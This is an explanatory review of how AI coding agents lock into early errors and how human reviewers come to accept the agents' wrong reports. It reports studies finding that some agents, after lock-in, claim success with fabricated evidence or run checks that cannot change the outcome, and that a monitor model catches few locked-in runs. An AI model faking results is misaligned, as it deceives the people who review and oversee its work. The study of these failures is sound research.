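# Error lock-in in long AI agent runs and in the people who review them

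## What error lock-in means, with an example

Error lock-in is one way an AI agent can fail at a long task. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as commands or searches, and reading the results. It can adopt a false belief early, build on it for dozens of steps and still produce a report that seems coherent. *Lock-in* is the point after which no recovery is observed. A person who reads the report may then accept the same belief. The human half of the problem is older than language models. Psychologists and physicians have studied for decades how people cling to a first impression or trust a machine too much.

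A language model's "belief" here is a statement about the task or its surroundings that later steps depend on, whether the agent writes it out or implies it by its actions. The word does not imply anything about whether the model has an inner life.

### A run that went wrong at step 2

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a study of coding agents that work in a command-line terminal. The agent used GPT-5, now an old model, and a program named Terminus2 passed its commands to the terminal and returned the output. The task came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks scored by automatic tests. The agent had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks.

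At step 2 the agent noted that it was in a folder named /app and set out to find the repository and move into it. It wrote a compound command to search below the current folder for an item named .git (the hidden folder where git keeps its records), work out which folder contained it, and change to that folder. The terminal printed nothing, so the agent assumed the command had worked and carried on, but it was still in /app.

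Zhao and colleagues write only that the change of directory failed silently. A likely explanation is that the search found nothing, so dirname, a small utility the agent used to cut a path down to its parent folder, received an empty piece of text. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *dirname* page, the utility then returns a single period and a status code that means success. A single period stands for the current folder, so the command would have left the terminal where it already was. Nothing would have malfunctioned, and the agent would have seen the same blank output as after a successful change of directory. One more command, to print the name of the current folder, would have shown that the directory hadn't changed.

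At step 6 the agent used git to check the name of the current branch (a line of development), created a branch called main and began to lay out the site. The published record shows no output here either. This is a little odd, since git normally prints an error when run outside a repository; perhaps the record is abridged. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote every page of the site into /app, and no error appeared. At step 23 it tried to stage the finished work for saving, and git printed the error "not a git repository".

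### The vocabulary of a run

An agent's *trajectory*, or run, is the full record of its steps on one task. Each step has a thought, an action and an observation. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses the same format for the trajectories that its human annotators receive. At step 2 of the git run, the thought was the plan to enter the repository, the action was the compound command, and the observation was the blank output.

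An *error* is a thought or action that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point. An observation is never itself an error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses this definition in its instructions for a judge model, a separate language model that assesses a run. The condition about evidence keeps a sensible step from being counted as an error just because it turned out badly. In the git run, the blank output was ambiguous, and the agent's error was to treat it as confirmation. "I am inside the repository" was a *false premise*, an unverified and wrong assumption on which later steps depended.

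The agent's *context* is the text the model receives when it produces its next step, typically the task instructions plus the trajectory so far. The agent has no other view of the machine. By step 15, for example, the context of the git run contained a plan to enter the repository, no terminal errors and a growing number of finished pages. Someone reading it from the top would have found little reason to doubt the premise.

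Zhao and colleagues keep "error" for a bad step and "failure" for the outcome of the whole run. What joins them is the *decisive error*, the error that, looking back, determined that the run would fail. It need not be the first. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned the idea into a test. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a trajectory τ ends in failure and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed trajectory and replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one. Leave all earlier steps alone, adjust the later ones accordingly, and call the result τ′. The error at step t is decisive if

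Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

Where several steps pass the test, Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest. (They wrote it for teams of agents, so their version also tracks which agent acted.)

Read literally, the test counts too many errors as decisive. If every later step may also be corrected, then fixing even a trivial slip turns a failed run into a success, as long as the run could still be saved at that point. The test works only if later steps change solely as a result of the corrected step. Step 2 of the git run passes this narrower test. If the agent had ended up in the right folder, the same sixteen steps of page-writing would have put the site in the right place. In practice, nobody reruns the task to check, and a human annotator who has seen the whole run judges which error in a published trajectory was decisive.

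Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6. In their figure, they describe the agent as building in the wrong folder "irreversibly", but their definition is weaker, and I think it is the better one to use. They define lock-in as the step after which they saw no recovery, and they say they don't know whether recovery was possible. Nothing in the published steps suggests that it was impossible. At step 12 or step 20, the agent could have looked for the repository again and moved the pages. Lock-in therefore describes only what happened in one run. A second attempt from the same position might recover, but the first would still have locked in at step 6.

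The *first visible sign* is the earliest step at which something outside the agent's reasoning shows that the run has gone wrong. In this example, it is git's message at step 23. Lock-in came four steps after the decisive error, an interval that Zhao and colleagues call the fix window, and the first visible sign came seventeen steps after lock-in. In other runs, a sign can appear before lock-in, while the run is still recoverable, and the agent can overlook it.

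### A reviewer who has only the report

If the agent had stopped at step 22 and written its *final summary*, its own closing account of what it did and found, it might have reported that it had located the repository, created the branch main and built all the pages. Only the claim about the pages would have been true, but the whole summary would have agreed with the agent's thoughts along the way. An engineer might then have had ten minutes to approve the work and only this summary to read, as is common for reviewers.

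*Anchoring* means giving too much weight to the first information or hypothesis one meets. The engineer reads that the agent found the repository and judges everything afterwards in light of that claim. *Confirmation bias* is the habit of seeking evidence for a hypothesis one already holds and reading ambiguous evidence in its favour. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, separate the two by stage, with anchoring affecting how people first weigh information and confirmation bias affecting how they search and interpret afterwards. An engineer who opens /app, sees good-looking pages and feels reassured is showing confirmation bias. The pages would look the same in either folder, but the project's git history could show which folder it is.

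*Premature closure* is accepting a diagnosis early and giving less consideration to what follows. The engineer is satisfied after two lines and skims the rest. Unlike confirmation bias, which can keep a person busy for hours, premature closure leads a person to do less and less work. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, object to listing it among the biases. They see it as a consequence of a physician's confidence in an early, biased hypothesis, and blame the misleading information instead.

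*Diagnostic momentum* is the growing acceptance of a diagnostic label as it passes from one clinician to the next without anyone re-examining it. The same thing would happen if the engineer wrote "site built in repository" on the project's task list and a colleague scheduled the release based on that entry. By then, no one would know that the claim was based on a blank line at step 2.

*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without checking it closely enough to catch its errors. The usual formal definition, by Mosier and colleagues and quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet* in a discussion of hiring software, covers omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires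 providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Whether well-written prose makes the bias worse is an open question. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it found had not tested it directly.

One careless approval can fit several of these descriptions. Martínez and Martínez point out that anchoring and confirmation bias both leave a person holding on to a first impression against the evidence, and that the final verdict alone does not reveal which bias caused it.

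### Making, noticing and undoing an error

A pass rate combines three separate things: how often an agent makes errors, whether anyone notices them, and whether anyone undoes them. An agent that makes twenty errors and fixes them all still delivers a working website. The git run failed because of a single assumption that was never corrected.

Some errors need no repair. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which the agent miscounts four search results as two, but no later decision depends on the count. They trace each error through the trajectory and record whether the agent resolved it and whether it affected the outcome, such as through a wrong order already submitted or a requirement that the end product still violates. A resolved error can also affect the outcome. If the repair used up more than half of the run, they treat the error as a possible cause of the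 failure, since little of the run may remain for the task itself.

To notice an error, the agent has to respond to a sign of it and trace that sign to the right cause. Suppose that at step 23 the agent had responded to git's message by creating a new repository in /app. That would take one short command and make the message go away, but the website would still be outside the repository that the task was about. The agent would have noticed a symptom without correcting the decisive error. An agent could also stop making the error without noticing it. If it started writing out full folder names at step 8 for some unrelated reason, it might put the remaining pages in the right place and never register that it had been working in the wrong folder. Qi and colleagues would not count that as a resolution, because they require later steps to return to the point explicitly and produce evidence that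 overrides the mistake.

Reviewers can also stop halfway. An engineer who rejects the work because the website does not appear in the repository has noticed the failure but has not yet found the error, which occurred twenty-one steps earlier.

### The comparison with medicine

Physicians work under conditions that resemble a long agent run in several respects, and researchers have been studying physicians' mistakes for much longer. Physicians receive evidence in sequence, first the patient's history, then the examination, then the laboratory results. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* points out that confirmation bias is more likely when information arrives piece by piece. Emergency physicians also form most of their hypotheses without conscious effort at the very start of an encounter, according to Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020)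 in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*.

Physicians then act on a provisional hypothesis, which changes the evidence. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) describes a patient with sepsis who arrives with dangerously low blood pressure, receives fluids and antibiotics, and reaches the ward with a normal reading. A ward team that sees only the current reading will underestimate the danger. Something similar happened in /app, where sixteen steps of competent work produced a project that looked healthy.

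The closest parallel is the handoff between medical teams. An emergency department may admit a patient with "gastritis" who turns out to have had a heart attack. Kshatri warns that if the label is passed on without the reasoning behind it, the next team may inherit "a conclusion rather than a differential diagnosis" (the list of conditions that are still possible). Kshatri does not object to working labels, which emergency physicians need. The harm comes from leaving out that the label is provisional. In the git run, the engineer would have gone straight to step 2 if the summary had included the line "I assumed the change of directory worked and did not check".

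The comparison with clinicians can mislead, more so for the agent than for the reviewer. Martínez and Martínez list time pressure, interruptions, fatigue and the load of managing several patients among the things that make clinicians more prone to bias. Fatigue and patient load don't affect a language model at step 22. Some remedies may not carry over for the same reason. Hartigan and colleagues explain that checklists help stressed clinicians partly by reducing reliance on memory, but an agent whose context holds the whole trajectory can still refer to step 2. The names of the biases also imply theories about human minds. Calling it "anchoring" when a model sticks to its first answer describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. Researchers can test for the cause in models in a way they can't in medicine, because they can restart an agent from step 2 with one line changed but can't rerun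 a patient's case.

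## When agent runs go wrong and when they stop being recoverable

The git run is one of 1,184 failed runs that Zhao and colleagues labelled step by step. Its decisive error came early, at step 2, but half of the failed runs had theirs by step 7.

The runs came from seven models, three proprietary (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four with open weights (Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Each model ran in three scaffolds, which are programs such as Terminus2 that connect a model to a computer. Terminal-Bench has 240 tasks, so a full set would have had 5,040 runs, but 1,197 of them broke off or never finished. Zhao and colleagues kept the 89 tasks for which they had runs from nearly every pairing of model and scaffold. That left 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps, and 610 of the runs succeeded. The discarded runs included timeouts. An agent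 that keeps returning to a wrong idea is likely to time out, so the set may underrepresent the longest failures.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then read each failed run in full and settled every label. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 for the causes of errors and at least 0.94 for the timing (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Some of that agreement may come from the shared draft, since people correcting the same text agree more often than people labeling from scratch. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, a software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 separately looked for the first mistake in 30 failed runs, without a draft, and gave the same answer for only 15. The tasks and instructions were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the second suggests that a label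 like "step 7" shouldn't be read as exact.

### The timing, and a puzzle about medians

Each failed run has a step for the decisive error (t_err), a step for lock-in (t_lock) and, if anything ever showed, a step for the first visible sign (t_obs). Two intervals follow from these:

fix window = t_lock − t_err

observability lag = t_obs − t_lock

The fix window is the time in which the run could still have recovered, judging by what happened later. The observability lag is how long a locked-in failure stays hidden. It is negative if a warning appears before lock-in.

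The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had locked in by about step 12. Among the runs with a visible sign, half had shown it by about step 16. Some runs went on far longer, which raises the averages to 42 steps for the whole run and about 12 for the decisive error.

From steps 7 and 12 one would expect a typical fix window of five steps, but the median window was a single step. Both figures can be right, because the run in the middle of one ranking need not be in the middle of the other. Five invented runs show how this works:

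| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Fix window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| E | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

Run C supplies the median decisive error and run D the median lock-in, so subtracting one from the other gives five steps, a window that none of the five runs had. Run A does most of the damage. It went wrong first but locked in late, which pushed the middle of the lock-in column down the list. (Averages don't have this problem. Here they are 9.2, 12 and 2.8, and the first two differ by exactly the third.)

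The real data is skewed in the same way. In 39.1% of the failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, leaving no window. But 43.9% had a window of at least three steps, and 239 runs, a fifth of the total, had more than ten. There was time to intervene in a large minority of runs, but someone who knew only that the median window was one step might not try.

Zhao and colleagues write that signs typically emerge around ten steps after the decisive error. They get this figure by subtracting the medians of two different groups, since some failed runs never showed a sign. The typical delay within one run could be shorter or longer.

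### Checking the labels by restarting the agent

An annotator who places lock-in at step 12 already knows that the run failed. *Executable Prefix Values* avoids this problem by measuring the agent's chances directly. The researchers took failed runs by an open-weight Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from software projects. They rebuilt the state of the machine after a given step and let the agent carry on from there, many times over, with fresh randomness. The share of successful continuations estimates V(h_t), the chance of success given the history h up to step t. The loss at step t is then

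Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

Over a failed run, the losses in the agent's chance of success add up to the chance it had at the start. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss. The point of no return is the first step from which the researchers could say, with 95% confidence at each later point they measured, that the chance of success was at most 15%. An agent can therefore still occasionally recover after this point.

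They did this for 47 failed runs, using more than 15,000 continuations. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through, close to the 26% (step 7 of 27) from Zhao and colleagues, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first change to the code. In one of them, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a plotting library. Nine of 32 continuations from before that search succeeded, and none of the 32 from after it did.

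This is good evidence that runs often go wrong early, but it counts against the idea of a single decisive error. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Zhao and colleagues assigned one decisive error to every failed run, so for runs like these their annotators would have had to pick one step from a gradual decline. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* also reports runs that fail without a single decisive mistake, and excludes them from its analysis of first mistakes. The software engineer's labels did poorly as well, since the agent's chances had not fallen at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that the researchers tested. Ten steps is a small sample, and the method works only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves, which were 21 out of 150.

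Errors come later in some kinds of task. In the 486 failed runs that Qi and colleagues annotated, the decisive error often fell in the middle or later part. Of these runs, 400 were simulated customer-service conversations, in which an agent has to collect information before deciding anything, and 86 were coding runs averaging about 120 steps. The human annotators may have dated some of these errors too late, as the model judges often did in the restart experiment. The judges tended to pick the step where the agent wrote its wrong idea into the code, but the measured loss usually came earlier, while the agent was still reading files.

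Restarts can also test whether a run is really stuck. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, collected 50 runs that had ended after failing the same requirement five times in a row. They copied the final state of each run, told the agent to try a different approach and let it continue. The agent recovered in 8% of cases, and in 30% when it started from identical copies but could also return its files and context to an earlier step and keep a note of what it had learned. So a run that did not recover may still have been recoverable, particularly if the agent can undo its work.

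Sometimes an agent can't repair the damage by carrying on. In another of their runs, the agent had to leave six deliberately malformed astronomy files untouched, but it ran a program in the wrong mode and overwrote them. It later made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent in the git run had a much easier repair because it only had to move its pages.

### What the decisive errors were

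Zhao and colleagues sort the causes into three groups. They call 57.9% of decisive errors *epistemic*, meaning the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it, but ignored, forgot or misread it. Another 32.8% were failures of competence, where the agent lacked some knowledge or executed a sensible plan badly. Most of the remaining 9.4% were obstacles in the environment.

False premises were the most common cause, at 30.7% of all decisive errors. Gaps in knowledge came next at 24.0%, followed by ignoring a stated requirement at 14.9%. Misreading output, ignoring warnings and acting before basic checks each accounted for about 4%.

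In one of their examples, a run went wrong because the agent misread an error message. The agent, running on Gemini, had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and set its access rules. It began its first command with sudo, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and the terminal returned "sudo: not found". The agent concluded that it had no administrator rights, when the error meant only that sudo wasn't installed.

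The record contains at least two clues to the contrary. The agent's second command was to create the folder without sudo and, if that succeeded, to create a user group with sudo. The same message came back. Since the second half runs only if the first half works, the folder must already have existed by then. The agent nevertheless announced that it lacked permission to create it, and moved the work first to a temporary folder and then to its own home folder. That home folder was /root, which belongs to the administrator account, so the agent had the rights it thought it lacked and didn't need sudo.

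It finished by checking the access rules, which were correct, on a folder in the wrong place.

This example also shows that the boundaries between categories are unclear. Zhao and colleagues file it under false premises, but one could also call it misread output or a gap in knowledge about what "not found" means. Calling it a knowledge gap would move it from the epistemic group to the competence group. The kappa of 0.83 means that the annotators applied the definitions consistently, but different definitions could still produce different shares. The ranking of the groups is more robust than the shares, since epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 pairings of model and scaffold, with shares of 44% to 80%.

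### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In the others, the agent kept working, and Zhao and colleagues classified each run by the activity that took up most of its remaining steps.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops or declares failure | 18% | 4% | 2 |
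| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem took the most steps. An agent in this state detects that something is wrong but misdiagnoses the cause, and it tries one plausible fix after another. Together with repetition, this pattern accounted for about two thirds of all steps after lock-in.

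Empty checks were more common and used far fewer resources. They also make a reviewer's job harder, because a run that ends with several passing checks looks careful. The agent in the sudo example could show a real printout of correct access rules.

Fabrication is more common than the table suggests. It was the main activity in 15% of the failed runs but occurred in 26%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause of it, because 84% of it began at or after lock-in, and the median start was exactly at lock-in. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because lock-in is the point after which no recovery follows, and an agent that has started to fake its results has usually stopped trying to recover. If an agent fakes a test result at step 15 instead of fixing the program, an annotator has good reason to place lock-in at step 15. In such a run, fabricating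 may have ended the chance of recovery.

### What successful runs did differently

The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and the other 29% had no visible mistakes.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. That may be sensible, but some of the difference arises because a successful repair ends when it works, whereas an unsuccessful one continues until the agent gives up or runs out of steps. A strict limit would also cut off slow repairs that would have succeeded.

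Zhao and colleagues found that error signals, such as a failed test or an error message, appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but only 37% of the failed runs included a response before lock-in. They infer that recovery depends more on whether the agent acts on an error than on whether the error is visible.

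The gap is large, but the comparison favours the successful runs. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, whereas a successful run never locks in, so its agent has until the end to respond. Half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12, but the typical first warning sign came at about step 16, so many of their agents probably had no warning to respond to in time.

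The tasks may also differ. If easy tasks tend to produce clear error messages, agents will respond to errors more often and succeed more often on those tasks, even if responding contributes little. Comparing runs across different tasks can mislead. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção. Within a single agent's record, failed runs were longer than successful ones, but the relationship often reversed when they compared different agents on the same task.

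A better test is to vary whether the agent learns that it has failed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 consecutive requests on real software projects. Each request opened a new conversation, and the agent had to build on the code left by the previous requests. Hidden tests checked the work, but the agent didn't see the results. On average, agents completed 51% of the chains. In a second version, the agent received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair the work. Completion rose to 59%. In a separate comparison, a fresh start on the same code without the message didn't help, so the information made the difference, not the extra attempt alone.

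This shows that a signal can cause recovery. The effect ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of the ten models it was too small to distinguish from zero. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke, by 3 to 9 points. The experiment tested something slightly different from what the 92% and 37% figures measure, because its message came from outside and stated plainly that the work was wrong, whereas an agent at a terminal has to decide for itself whether an odd line of output matters. Recognising a problem may not be enough either. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents that took over a failed run succeeded in 15.6% of cases when they noticed the inherited error and 12.2% when they didn't.

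### Catching a failure while it happens

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a separate model could detect lock-in from the opening part of a run, without information about the outcome. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether the run had already locked in for each of 2,659 openings, taken from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor's alarms were usually correct, with a precision of 82%. But it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs (its recall) when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero.

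The requirements helped the monitor most with errors that are hard to detect without them. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for neglected requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises. It rose only from 38% to 42% for obstacles in the environment, since a blocked download is recognizable as a problem whatever the task is. The monitor raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs, so it wasn't just guessing that hard tasks would fail.

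Other attempts at early prediction have done no better once researchers control for the task. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied 147,002 coding runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. After reading the first 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a predictor ranked a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Most of the agents in their main collection had run tests by then, and a third had edited code. At 60,000 tokens, ranking accuracy in that collection had risen only to 56%.

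Many published predictors appear much better than this. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two bugs in the Django web framework to explain why. An agent fixed one bug in nine out of ten attempts and the other in one out of ten. A predictor that uses only these two rates, and no information from the runs themselves, scores 0.9 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It separates the harder bug from the easier one, but it can't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones on the same bug.

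Failures begin early but leave little trace. The file search at step 6 suggests that this is because an agent about to adopt a wrong diagnosis opens files and runs searches just like an agent about to adopt the right one. Srinivasan and colleagues relied on simple counts of actions, text embeddings and one small language model, so a stronger monitor might find something that these missed. In the restart experiment, restarting at well-chosen points would have raised expected success from 44% to 57%, but finding those points took about 331 continuations per run. When they simulated restarts based on predictions that took little compute, leaving the agent alone was better in 216 of 224 settings.

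### Whether newer models behave the same way

The models that Zhao and colleagues studied solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and the scaffold. Later models do far better. In experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 78.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 without rewinding. The size of the gap is uncertain because this is a newer version of the benchmark and their agent could submit its work repeatedly and learn which requirement it had failed. Recovery also seems to have improved. Annotators for *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors in desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

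A higher success rate doesn't show when the remaining failures begin. Newer models may avoid simple false premises and fail later, on harder parts of the task. They may also take on longer tasks, in which step 7 is still early. Step counts from 2025 models are therefore a poor guide to a run in late 2026.

Agents still tend to build on mistakes they haven't noticed. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and all ten failed more often when the code for an earlier request in the chain was still broken. This is partly because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they worked on the original developers' code.

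Opus 5.5 did best, completing 66.7% of its chains. It succeeded on 96.5% of requests when everything they depended on worked and on 78.1% when three or more earlier requests were still broken. It repaired 30.1% of newly failing tests during the next request without a message, and 60.0% after one "verification failed" message.

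## Why one error makes the next more likely

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the process with a text one token longer. The probability of an output y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x is therefore

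P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

From the second factor on, the model conditions on its own output as well as the prompt. Suppose a model writing a biography gives 70% probability to the correct birth year, 1912, and 30% to 1921, but samples 1921. The text now contains "1921", with nothing to show that it was a 30% guess. Any age the model calculates from that year will be wrong, even if the arithmetic is right. The git agent's false premise entered its context in the same way.

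Errors don't necessarily multiply, because a model could in principle rely less on its own earlier text. Researchers have therefore had to measure how much one error affects the next.

### If errors were independent

The simplest assumption is that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever came before, and that the model never repairs an error. It then completes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a target s and taking logarithms gives

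H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time (p = 0.99), it has a 50% chance (s = 0.5) of completing about 69 steps (H) without an error. Raising p to 0.999 raises H to about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step matter far more on long tasks than short tasks suggest. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, had used similar arithmetic to argue that large language models must fail at long outputs.

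Neither assumption holds well. Agents do repair errors, as most successful coding runs show. The risk also varies from token to token, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of it comes from a small number of key tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate each and the rest are safe, the answer is correct 82% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that error rate, it would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts.

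Dependence between errors increases the number that follow the first one. Suppose an agent errs 1% of the time after a correct step but 90% of the time after an error. It still has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error, the same as if it erred 1% of the time on every step. But its errors come in clusters of ten on average, and over a long run they make up about 9% of all steps instead of 1%. An agent can often undo a single wrong command, but ten in a row may use up the rest of the run.

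A cluster of errors doesn't by itself show that one error causes the next, because a hard task produces many errors anyway. Researchers can separate the two explanations by inserting errors and seeing what follows, or by checking whether the model can avoid the later error in a different context.

### False claims that a model could recognise

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) took the second approach in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions, about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began more than 95% of their replies with "yes" or "no". A model generally can't work out such an answer in the single step that produces the first word, so the first word was often wrong, and the model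 then justified it in the rest of the reply.

GPT-4, for instance, denied that 9677 is prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is actually 9685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims when it saw them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues called this effect *hallucination snowballing* (a hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up). The result suggests that most of these claims came from the need to support the first word of the answer, not from ignorance. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because every claim in this second test was false and a model that tended to answer "no" would also have done well.

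Asking the models to think step by step cut their error rates to zero on the senator questions and to at most 30% on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. In one reply, ChatGPT counted three flights out of a city when there were two, and then invented the third.

### Planting errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues planted the errors themselves. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had been constant, that would correspond to about 95% per turn.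 Since it started out almost perfect, its accuracy must have fallen.

Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused the decline. To find out, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Length affected larger models less, and the very largest were nearly perfect. Planted errors lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more. Size didn't help with this effect, and even models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got worse. This is *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

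A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the true total was 57, the model's last answer was 50 and the next number was 10, an answer of 60 counted as correct. The falling scores therefore reflect new mistakes rather than an old one carried forward.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a by-product of *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A history of wrong sums acts as a set of examples, so the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at matching such patterns, which would explain why size didn't prevent the effect. The effect also seems to depend on how difficult each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they stayed accurate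 when they only had to add one to a counter, under conditions where the running sum had failed.

Simple copying may contribute too. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most coding agents. Each model saw a record of a failed tool call (a request to an outside program) followed by the error message. Among four candidate calls, the probability of making the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral reply that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. From this comparison, Gumaan attributed 83% of the effect to the text of the call being in the context, and little to the models misreading the error. Telling the models not to repeat the call had no useful effect, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed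 76% of the increase.

Hiding a model's earlier text from it often helps, as expected if that text causes later errors. Sinha and colleagues got longer correct runs from a Gemma 3 model by showing it only the most recent turns. When a user reveals a task bit by bit, leaving out the assistant's earlier replies recovers much of the accuracy lost to an early misunderstanding, according to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026). *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) estimates that a model relied too heavily on its own past replies in about 14% of turns, based on 150 real conversations that another model classified.

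Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its working before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether none or all of the earlier answers were wrong. Writing out the working isn't enough on its own, because Gemma 3 models that did so without special training for it still self-conditioned. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards the thinking models for correct results, may have weakened their tendency to continue patterns in the context. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their thinking from earlier turns. In the working the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

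### Why the model's own uncertainty is a poor warning

A running sum has one right answer at every turn. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect instead in long factual answers, which Qwen3 models wrote with thinking turned off. Claude, with web search, labelled each claim supported or unsupported. Obscure topics produce many false claims whether or not one error leads to another, so the figures below cover only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

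| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported, after a supported claim | Unsupported, after an unsupported claim | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

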